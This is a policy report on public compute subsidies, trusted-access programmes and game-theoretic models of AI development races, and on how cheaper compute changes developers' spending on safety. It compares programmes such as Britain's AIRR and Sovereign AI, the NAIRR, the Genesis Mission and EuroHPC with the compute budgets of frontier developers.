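# Government compute subsidies and access programmes for safety-conscious AI developers

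## What compute subsidies are and how they could affect an AI race

A compute subsidy is public help that lowers what a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) pays for computing power. It may be a grant, a credit with a cloud provider, tax relief, or free time on a public machine. Governments in the United States, China and Europe already offer such subsidies. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) justifies them mainly as support for public goods, because universities and similar bodies produce knowledge that everyone can use but earn little from it and cannot afford the chips.

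Researchers who study AI risk have raised the possibility that, if racing leads the developers of the most advanced systems to neglect safety, a government might also use cheap compute or access to advanced models to influence the race. One version of the idea would favour developers that put safety first.

### Compute and its cost

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Nagar and Eaves note that more compute has tended to give better results both in training, which produces the model, and in inference, which is the work the model does each time someone uses it. The chips are expensive because demand is high and the supply chain is specialised. Firms such as Nvidia design them, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes most of the leading ones.

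Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so compute made up a little over half of its operating costs. Based on 2025 figures compiled by the research group Epoch AI, compute made up about 57 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese developers, and about 70 percent at Anthropic. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on press reports.

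Developers also have to buy compute years ahead. By November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1*. It must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

Public programmes provide far less compute than leading developers use. Nagar and Eaves put the National AI Research Resource pilot, the best-known American scheme, at the equivalent of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in use by OpenAI at the end of 2025. A subsidy would have to be far larger than the pilot to affect a race between leading developers.

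### How a developer divides its compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's compute into three uses: capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm; and serving customers. All three draw on the same chips, so compute used for safety does not improve the next model or earn money from the current one. In the reference case, Gan assumes that 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers.

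The actual split between research and inference varies by developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 percent.

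Figures for safety's share of compute are harder to find. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, safety work used roughly 4 percent of the company's total compute. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent systems over four years.

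These percentages depend on how a company separates safety research from capability research, since legitimate safety research can also make a model more capable. Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers publicly report three things, including compute allocation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could log every workload and how auditors could check the result, and propose a rule for distinguishing capability research from other research.

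Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute when a regulator wants more safety research. In one simulation, taking it from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. The 75 percent is an input to the scenario, so the result depends on Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. A subsidy would add publicly funded compute as a third source, which could in principle let a developer do more safety research without taking compute from customers or capability research. But the developer might use the extra compute for something else. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and a developer can move compute between uses within such a pool as it likes.

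### Racing: an example with two developers

Racing means moving faster and spending less on safety than a developer would choose if no rival could beat it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early formal model of racing in 2016. A simpler example with invented numbers can show how it works.

Developers A and B each have 100 units of compute. A careful developer spends 50 units on safety and 50 on capability, and has a 95 percent chance of not causing a disaster. A developer that cuts corners spends 10 on safety and 90 on capability, which lowers that chance to 80 percent. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the two developers' combined capability spending. The winner takes the whole prize, but only if neither developer causes a disaster. The probability that neither does is the aggregate safety of the race.

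| Choices | Aggregate safety | A wins, no disaster | B wins, no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| A cuts corners, B careful | 76% | 49% | 27% |
| Both cut corners | 64% | 32% | 32% |

If B is careful, A does better by cutting corners (49 percent against 45). If B cuts corners, A still does better by cutting corners too (32 against 27). B faces the same choice, so both cut corners, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. A developer with no rival would compare only 95 percent with 80, and would be careful.

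The result depends on the numbers chosen. In the example, a developer loses only the prize if there is a disaster, and caution would be more attractive if it stood to lose more. The example also assumes that the developers cannot make a binding agreement.

Some testimony suggests that real developers feel this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus as a warning to investors that the company will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has argued that competition could make it harder to prioritise safety. Neither statement measures how much safety work competition displaces.

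The example assumes that fifty units of safety work give the same protection however capable the system is. In practice, a more capable system may be harder to make safe. The extent to which this is so is the safety-performance tradeoff. Where it is steep, a developer that speeds up needs more safety work just to stay as safe as it was. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the case of a self-driving mode that works on city streets as well as highways, which makes the car more capable but the same level of safety harder to reach. The tradeoff can also be slight, or even reversed. Few people will buy an unsafe self-driving car, so a maker needs safety to compete in that market.

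### The forms of help

Public help can enter such a race in several ways, and they have different effects.

A government can lower the price of compute for everyone, for instance through data-centre tax relief open to any developer. This does not directly give any developer a lead. Every developer can afford more safety work and more capability work, and Jensen and colleagues built a model of compute prices to find out which grows faster.

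A government can instead lower the price for one developer, with a grant or free computing time on a public machine. Cloud companies already make similar deals with chosen partners, and Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. This changes the developers' relative positions as well as their budgets. The recipient pulls ahead or catches up, and its rivals may change their plans in response.

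Governments can also tie compute to safety work. A conditional subsidy goes only to developers that meet a stated safety requirement. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary of the model, suggests a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, and argues that help with conditions is probably much better than simply changing prices. A government could also restrict the use of the compute itself to safety research. Unlike an ordinary price cut, both approaches require someone to check that developers comply.

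Capability access, unlike a subsidy, need not lower anyone's compute bill. It is restricted permission to use an advanced model, or restricted knowledge of how its developer made it. Companies already restrict access on their own initiative. Anthropic, for example, has trusted access programmes meant to block misuse of its technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In a race, a leader (the developer or state that is ahead) could offer access to a laggard that agrees to hold back. Sharing knowledge of how to build a model carries a different risk for the leader from permitting its use, because only the permission can be withdrawn later.

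### The case for favouring safety-conscious developers

A safety-conscious developer, in the broad sense, gives safety more weight than its rivals do. The basic argument for helping such a developer is that someone is going to build advanced AI, it would be better if that developer were careful, and cheap compute improves a careful developer's chances.

Not everyone who wants public action goes that far. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, ask only that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. Actively favouring those labs is a stronger proposal, and it rests on five premises:

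1. The government can identify the safety-conscious developers.
2. Extra compute makes them safer.
3. Their rivals do not respond by cutting corners.
4. The help is additional: it pays for safety work that would not otherwise have happened.
5. The recipient stays safety-conscious once it is ahead.

Later sections test each of these. What each one requires is easy enough to state.

To identify safety-conscious developers, a government needs some sign that a careless developer could not easily copy. Safe Superintelligence, a company that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, says that it will keep safety ahead of capabilities, and Anthropic tells investors that it takes a different approach from a typical company. Both may be sincere, but once a subsidy depends on such statements, every developer has a reason to make them. The term "safety-conscious" also has more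 than one meaning. A developer might think that safety is hard to achieve or that a disaster would be very harmful, and a government could choose different recipients depending on which of these it looked for.

The second premise is about how the recipient uses the compute. The same chips can be used for safety and capability research, so a careful developer that gets more compute may become safer, more capable, or both. If the safety-performance tradeoff is steep, a developer could increase its safety research and still release a riskier system than before.

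The example of A and B shows why the third matters. Suppose the government gives A 50 free units. A can now spend 50 on safety and 100 on capability, and does better by being careful whatever B does. B keeps cutting corners. Aggregate safety rises from 64 to 76 percent, which is the result the subsidy's supporters hope for.

In another version of the example, a developer that cuts corners has a 70 percent chance of avoiding disaster instead of 80, with everything else the same. Without the subsidy, neither developer gains by cutting corners as long as the other is careful, and aggregate safety is 90 percent if both are careful. When A receives the same 50 free units, B's chance of winning without a disaster is 30 percent if it stays careful and between 31 and 32 percent if it cuts corners, so it cuts corners. Aggregate safety falls to about 67 percent, even though A has behaved exactly as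 the government wanted.

Additionality is the part of the subsidised safety work that would not have been done without the subsidy. Suppose developer A already planned to use 50 units of its own compute for safety, and the government gives it another 50 for safety research only. A can use the government's units for the work it had planned and move its own 50 to capability work. This meets every condition of the subsidy, but A does no extra safety work and the public has paid to speed up the race.

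The last premise is that the developer will stay careful. Its caution may depend on what its current leaders believe, and its leaders can change. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and a trust to take over after that. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Success also gives a company more to lose by slowing down. By the time a government learns that its chosen developer has changed, the developer has already used the compute it was given, and the government can only withhold the next instalment.

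## Existing programmes and how they choose recipients

Governments already give away a good deal of computing time, mostly to scientists and startups and seldom to the leading AI companies. Officials choose recipients for scientific merit, commercial promise or usefulness to the country. The published selection rules of the British, American and European programmes do not require developers to show that they are more careful than their rivals. When these programmes address safety, it is usually as a subject that some recipients study.

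### British supercomputers and startups

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of two publicly funded supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,444 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), so it is about as large as the whole American research pilot. The government has pledged more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030, as Salmon reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026).

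Startups get access to these machines through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that works like a venture capital firm. In April 2026 it made its first investment, in the infrastructure company Callosum, and gave six other startups computing time. The UK government lists the six in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Prima Mente and Twig Bio build AI models for biology. Cosine makes coding agents for defence and regulated industries, and Cursive is working on agents that learn from use. Odyssey builds models that learn how the world works from images and sound, and Doubleword sells software for running AI models.

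Each startup can receive up to one million free GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so a million would be enough to run about 114 chips continuously for a year.

Sovereign AI requires applicants to do substantial AI research and development in the UK. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for choosing among them: strategic relevance to the country, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. The fund also does due diligence and expects recipients to obey the law, including copyright law. A company that makes safety tools can qualify because "Trust & assurance" is one of the fund's six focus areas. But the four criteria give no extra credit to a company for being cautious in how it develops other products, such as coding agents.

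In return for the compute, several of the startups gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investment, which generally lets the holder take up an investment before the company can offer it to someone else. This gives the government a chance to share in a recipient's growth, but no control over how much safety work the recipient does. It could also make officials less willing to slow the company down later, because doing so would reduce the value of the government's investment.

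Demand for the fund's compute far exceeds supply. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (Sovereign AI, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in total. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran continuously. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to startups. Competition for places is strong enough that a safety criterion would have a real effect if the government added one.

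A second route, open to companies as well as researchers, offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI in 2026. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) required applicants to review one another's proposals and allowed officials to use a partial lottery among those that scored well. Reviewers considered scientific quality, experience with GPUs, and how applicants would handle "ethical or responsible research and innovation" issues. This last criterion is the closest thing to a safety test in the British compute schemes, though it appears to cover only the proposed project and not the applicant's wider record.

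The same call had two rules that bear on additionality. Applicants could gain credit by showing that their project would be impossible without the AIRR. Companies also had to pay part of the cost. For industrial research, free compute could cover at most 70 percent of a small company's project costs, so a company that received £700,000 worth had to find at least £300,000 itself. This screens out projects the company does not value. But companies can most easily pay towards projects they had already planned, so meeting the rule does not show that the work is additional.

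Salmon reports that consultants at London Economics judged the AIRR's first phase a success. They found that 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. These figures don't measure whether free compute makes a developer any safer.

Sovereign AI also buys products. It has up to £100 million for contracts with small British companies, which keep the intellectual property. One of its first four challenges is to find ways to manage the risks of AI agents. Through this challenge, the government pays for safety work it can inspect, without having to decide whether the supplier is safety-conscious in general.

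### American programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mainly serves people outside the large companies, including academics, teachers, students, startups and small businesses. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and has counted more than 800 research projects since 2024. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors take part, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The programme relies partly on company donations. Nagar and Eaves note that Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources.

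Some NAIRR projects concern safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR computers to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A group at Northeastern University is building a facility for studying how language models process information internally. NSF presents these projects, along with others on crop pests and cervical cancer, as examples of what researchers can do with the compute. It does not describe safety as a condition for getting access.

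The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science, is much larger. More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, which covers research awards, datasets and facilities as well as compute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Officials chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. One $293 million funding round required large teams to include a private partner. More companies took part in the 278 projects than any other type of organisation, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

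In October 2026, eleven companies pledged a further $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, and the other six between $50 million and $100 million each.

The companies pledged credits rather than cash, and no public money is involved. The Vanguard USA points out that the White House did not say over what period the companies would deliver the credits, how agencies would divide them or how their value was calculated. A credit may cost the donor much less than its stated price if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but few chips are idle at present. The Straits Times, in *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives*, notes that it is unclear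 how companies will set capacity aside for scientists when other customers will pay so much for it.

Amazon Web Services has given the clearest terms. It will provide up to $50 million in cloud credits over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners, who must propose projects that fit federal priorities.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had already announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in July, including direct funding and access to models as well as compute. The October total may include some of these commitments, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

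The pledges also move compute from the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to scientists. The companies may gain users and political goodwill, but the programme does not help any of them train its next model ahead of the others.

Despite its name, National Compute is a private company, funded by venture capital firms and institutional investors. It combines capacity from several cloud and chip providers and lets researchers, companies and agencies pay for what they use. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Politico, reports that the company planned to give the Genesis Mission $100 million in credits, and that each public-sector user would get a further $100. Its co-founder Anjney Midha is also behind Amp, which pools computing power for smaller organisations, as The Star described in *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). The White House list of October donors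 includes a $100 million pledge from Amp and none under National Compute's name, so this is probably the same gift that Antena 3 reported.

National Compute also has a safety programme, which government agencies can use to test AI models before deciding whether to adopt them. A model's developer would then choose whether to release the model. Antena 3 mentions no plan to reward developers with compute if their models do well.

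### Europe, California and China

The European Union shares supercomputers among its members through EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Nagar and Eaves report that researchers from universities, public bodies and industry can apply to use the machines for free. Companies must agree to publish their results. This obligation is stronger than the British fund's investment rights, and a leading developer would probably find it hard to accept because it would have to share its findings with rivals. Publication would spread safety research, but also any capability research done on the same machines.

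EuroHPC's newer AI factories combine supercomputers with support for startups and established industries, in fields such as health and manufacturing. The EU planned to have 15 factories by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed AI gigafactories, much larger sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

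CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups in California, was still a proposal when Nagar and Eaves wrote in August 2025. The state bill behind it, SB 53, set up a commission to study the idea but gave no details such as a budget or a rule for choosing users. The bill has since become law.

China has gone further in giving a large developer access to state computers. Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on supercomputers at the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory. Official documents name companies as well as universities among the intended users of the country's computing network. Nagar and Eaves describe the network's purpose as economic growth and research, and note that American export controls limit how many advanced chips it can offer.

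### Compute for safety researchers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, the clearest example of public support specifically for safety. The project funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers in any discipline could apply, and the funded projects were in eight countries.

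Alignment Project grantees may also get compute. When the project began in July 2025, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million of cloud credits, as the UK government announced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. These credits, meant for an international field of research, are worth no more than a few startups' maximum awards from Sovereign AI. Officials consider a project's length, the type of organisation and its technical needs when deciding what each project should receive, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

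The money comes from governments, companies and philanthropies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are also among the funders. The announcements do not specify how much of the rest is public money.

Outside researchers who receive a grant of this sort can publish any better way they find to make models safe, and every developer can then use it. Unlike a subsidy to a developer, the grant gives no company a lead in the race, and the government does not have to judge any company's motives. But the grant cannot make a developer spend its own compute on applying what the researchers find.

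It is also unclear how long the project will last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. The institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Restricted models for vetted users

Some developers give selected users access to models that are not available to the public. In a letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described one such scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber (Lehane, 2026). It provides OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity models to organisations with verified responsibility for defending computer systems, so that they can prepare before criminals or hostile states have similar tools.

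This is capability access, but OpenAI decides who gets it and chooses users by their job. A rival developer could not earn access by promising to spend more on safety. Users can run the model without learning how OpenAI built it, so the scheme does little to change which developer is ahead. The UK AI Security Institute has what it calls priority access to top models, again as a body that studies them rather than as a competitor.

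Lehane's letter also asks Congress for "strategic compute", meaning chips and data centres that the government would control and use to run advanced models for its own purposes. Lehane compares this to the national petroleum reserve and cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. Such spending is a purchase rather than a subsidy, but a developer could gain revenue and influence if the government chose to run its models.

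### The amounts beside a frontier developer's bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, or about $49 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to spend the equivalent of each programme at that rate, with pounds converted at $1.30 and euros at $1.15. GPU hours are valued at $4.89, the rental price given in LeoDex's *AMP PBC Raises $1.3B for GPU Utility Grid to Democratize AI Compute*. That price is for a newer and faster Nvidia chip than those in the British awards, so their true value is probably lower.

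| Help | Who pays | Amount | Anthropic spends as much in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Sovereign AI compute award | Public | $4.9 million at most | 2.4 hours |
| Alignment Project, first round | Public and private | £27 million | 17 hours |
| National Compute's gift | Private | $100 million | 2 days |
| Sovereign AI, whole fund | Public | £500 million | 13 days |
| EuroHPC, average year | Mostly public | €1 billion | 23 days |
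| Genesis, company pledges | Private | $2.4 billion | 7 weeks |
| Genesis, federal commitments | Public | $5 billion | 14 weeks |

Even these figures overstate the programmes' size, because much of the money in the bigger ones pays for things other than compute, many recipients share it, and the Genesis sums may cover several years.

Counting chips gives a similar result. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to supply a startup's million GPU hours in about 35 minutes. If Britain expands the AIRR twentyfold, it will have roughly 109,000 H100 equivalents in 2030, about 6 percent of what OpenAI had five years earlier. A European gigafactory would probably have somewhat more than the AIRR, because its chips would be newer.

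National Compute's plans are closer to the necessary size. The company has allocated 750 megawatts so far and wants to reach 2 gigawatts by 2030. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 750 megawatts would run around 500,000 of them. But the company intends to sell that capacity to many customers, and it gives away only credits.

None of these programmes could therefore decide a race between today's leading developers. They might matter more in a race between startups, because a million GPU hours could determine whether a small company trains a competitive model. Sovereign AI says it wants to help its startups compete with the best in the world.

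A government that wanted to influence the leading developers would need a different policy tool. In 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government guarantee financing for AI infrastructure, then softened the suggestion after criticism. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that companies will spend about $2 trillion on AI data centres in the United States by 2030. A guarantee for 1 percent of that would cover $20 billion of investment, four times the federal commitment to Genesis. It would cost the government far less than that unless borrowers defaulted, but it could make compute cheaper for the developers that received it.

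### How far safety-conscious developers benefit

Developers' approaches to safety mattered little in the selection of the Genesis Mission's first partners. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that these organisations had either answered a request for information or already had active projects with the department. Developers could join by either route regardless of their safety records.

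The existing advantages for safety work are indirect. A company that sells safety tools can win a British contract or fit one of Sovereign AI's focus areas. Alignment researchers could apply for grants, but applications have closed. Neither advantage helps a safety-conscious developer compete with a less careful rival to build advanced models. Most safety-specific funding is also small compared with funding for science and growth, and part of it comes from the developers themselves.

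A Brookings commentary notes that the United States gave land and loans to railroad companies in the 1860s, and that some of them then charged captive customers as much as they could. It argues that, as a condition of public support, AI infrastructure should be open to everyone on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A government could meet that standard and still require the same safety audit of every applicant. Reserving cheap compute for a developer it had picked out as unusually careful would be harder to reconcile with the standard, and would also invite accusations of political favouritism.

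Paying for safety research would take a smaller subsidy than changing which developer wins. If safety work uses roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's compute, as the company's one-week estimate suggests, it cost about $360 million in the first half of 2026. A subsidy of that amount could double Anthropic's safety compute if it paid only for work the company would not otherwise have done, and it would be less than a sixth of what the eleven companies pledged to Genesis.

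## How cheaper compute changes spending on safety

Unless the government attaches conditions, a developer that gets cheaper compute decides for itself how much of it to use for safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model of that decision, a price cut can lead every developer to buy more safety research and still make a disaster more likely, because each developer also builds a more capable system that is harder to make safe.

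### The model

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses x units to improve performance, meaning how capable its system is, and y units to make the system safe. Performance, p, depends on x:

p = B × x^β

B is the developer's productivity, and β measures how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer has to quadruple x to double its performance. Good evidence supports a power law of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The pattern could break down at larger scales, and better performance does not always attract customers. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved in line with the scaling laws.

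Safety depends on y, but also on performance:

s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of safety. A is the productivity of safety work, α measures how strongly safety responds to compute, and θ measures the size of the tradeoff between safety and performance. At θ = 1, a developer that doubles its performance halves its odds of safety unless it does more safety work. At θ = 0, performance does not affect safety. A negative θ means more capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence for this formula than for the first, and relied mainly on two studies of AI assistants from 2021 and 2022.

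Performance determines who wins the race. A developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times out of three. The prize is worth 1, and a developer collects it only if it wins and there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every developer pays a cost d. A developer therefore tries to maximise:

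(chance of winning with no disaster) − d × (chance of a disaster) − r × (x + y)

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their base case, any developer can cause a disaster, so aggregate safety is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. This fits accidents that could happen during training or testing, before anyone has won. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so aggregate safety is the average of those chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. This fits dangers that arise once the leading system is in wide use. Suppose A is 95 percent safe and wins 70 percent of the time, and B is 80 percent safe and wins the other 30 percent. Aggregate safety is 76 percent if either can cause a disaster, but 90.5 percent if only the winner can, because B's lower safety then matters only when B wins.

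All developers choose x and y at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Jensen and colleagues could not find a general formula for it, so they found it by computer, adjusting each developer's choice in turn until none had reason to change.

### A price cut for identical developers

The effect of a general price cut depends on whether safety keeps up when developers do more of everything. Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives:

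s = (A ÷ B^θ) × y^α × x^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both x and y by the same number c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The α comes from the extra safety compute, and the −θβ comes from the extra performance. When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so a developer that increases x and y by the same factor becomes less safe.

Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers aggregate safety if θ is above the same threshold, α/β, and raises it if θ is below. This holds under both ways of combining risk.

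If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose two developers each start with odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. If either can cause one, aggregate safety is 81 percent. Both developers then double x and y. At θ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, so each developer's odds rise by a factor of 1.19 to 10.7 to 1. At θ = 1.5, the exponent is −0.25, so the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1.

Doubling both inputs shows the direction of the effect, but developers would not usually keep the same split when the price falls. The last two columns of the table show the equilibrium when the price halves and each developer would lose half the value of the prize in a disaster (d = 0.5).

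| θ | Each safe, inputs doubled | Both safe, inputs doubled | Each safe, price halved | Both safe, price halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| 1.5 | 88.3% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 79.9% |

The equilibrium changes are smaller because developers partly offset them. At θ = 1.5, risk is rising and developers gain more from reducing it, so each increases its safety compute by 109 percent and its performance compute by only 79 percent, though its system is still riskier than before. At θ = 0.5, the opposite happens. Developers have less risk left to remove, so they put more of the extra compute into performance.

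At θ = 1.5, spending on safety grows both in total and as a share of compute, but aggregate safety falls. A regulator that looked only at safety budgets would therefore wrongly conclude that safety was improving. It would also need to know how much safety work the more capable system requires. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, a developer that doubles its performance compute has to multiply its safety compute by about 2.8 to stay as safe as it was.

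Conversely, if θ is above the threshold, making compute more expensive for everyone improves safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes this as a restatement of the idea that slowing AI development would make it safer. A government that believed the tradeoff was steep would have a reason to tax compute, and data-centre tax relief open to any developer would counteract such a tax.

### A subsidy for one developer

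A subsidy to one developer also changes who is likely to win. In the model, a small subsidy can reduce safety, while a large enough one raises it towards 100 percent.

A small subsidy can do harm in two ways. The recipient buys more compute and builds a more capable system, which is riskier if θ is high. Its rival, now slightly behind, may also take more risk to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* notes that safety can be especially poor when one developer has only a small advantage, because the other can still hope to catch up by giving up some safety.

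When one developer receives a very large subsidy, its rival can hardly compete, so the recipient no longer needs to use additional compute to stay ahead. It would still lose the prize and incur the loss d if there were a disaster. Since safety research is cheap for the recipient, it does a great deal of it.

The table continues the example at θ = 1.5. Either developer can cause a disaster, but only A gets the discount. The last column shows what the government pays relative to the value of the prize.

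| A's discount | A safe | B safe | Both safe | A's chance of winning | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 80.7% | 56% | 0.08 prizes |
| 90% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 81.4% | 69% | 0.6 prizes |
| 99% | 93.1% | 91.2% | 84.9% | 82% | 4.3 prizes |
| 99.99% | 97.3% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 94% | 180 prizes |

The harm from the half-price subsidy is slight here, about a third of a percentage point. B cuts its safety compute by 4 percent and raises its performance compute by 1 percent. But larger subsidies also improve safety slowly. At a 99 percent discount, A uses about 95 times as much safety compute as it did without the subsidy, and the government spends more than four times what the race is worth to the winner to gain four percentage points of safety. These costs depend on the parameter values, and a higher α would make safety cheaper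 to buy. Still, safety becomes near-certain only as the price approaches zero, and a government could run out of money long before then.

When either developer can cause a disaster, the result also depends on θ being above zero. B becomes safer under the largest discounts because it almost gives up on performance, and a weak system is easy to make safe. At θ = 0, B's safety would depend only on its own safety compute. B would buy some because it still loses d in a disaster, but the amount would be limited, so aggregate safety would stay below 100 percent however little A paid. Jensen and colleagues omit this condition when they state their result for both ways of combining risk. The condition is unnecessary if only the winner can cause a disaster, because B almost never wins.

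Jensen and colleagues raise a more practical objection to their own model. In the model, developers want performance only because it helps them win, so a developer with an unbeatable lead has no use for more of it. If developers also value advanced AI arriving sooner, or earn more from a better system, a developer without serious rivals might still use the cheap compute to build a stronger system as fast as it could, and safety would not necessarily approach 100 percent. Real developers earn more from better models, so this exception probably covers the most important cases.

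### Helping the more productive developer

Developers also differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. Jensen and colleagues study a race in which one developer is twice as productive as the other (its B is twice as high). They compare halving the price for the more productive developer, for its rival, for both and for neither.

When any developer can cause a disaster, the better recipient depends on θ. If θ is low, neither developer gives up much safety by competing, and both are willing to invest in it. It is then better to help the laggard, because helping the more productive developer widens the gap and pushes the laggard to cut corners on safety. If θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. It is then better to help the more productive one, which relieves some of the pressure on it, because helping the laggard brings the two closer together and intensifies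 the race.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1. This range includes every case in which more capable systems are harder to make safe, and some in which they are easier. The more productive developer is more likely to win, so its safety matters more.

The government can use these comparisons to choose which developer to help, if it is going to help one. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues show, giving no subsidy is better than any of the three subsidies. Helping only the more productive developer is best in a middle range, where the tradeoff is fairly steep but not extreme. An enormous subsidy to either developer would still work as described above, so the choice between them matters only when the budget is limited.

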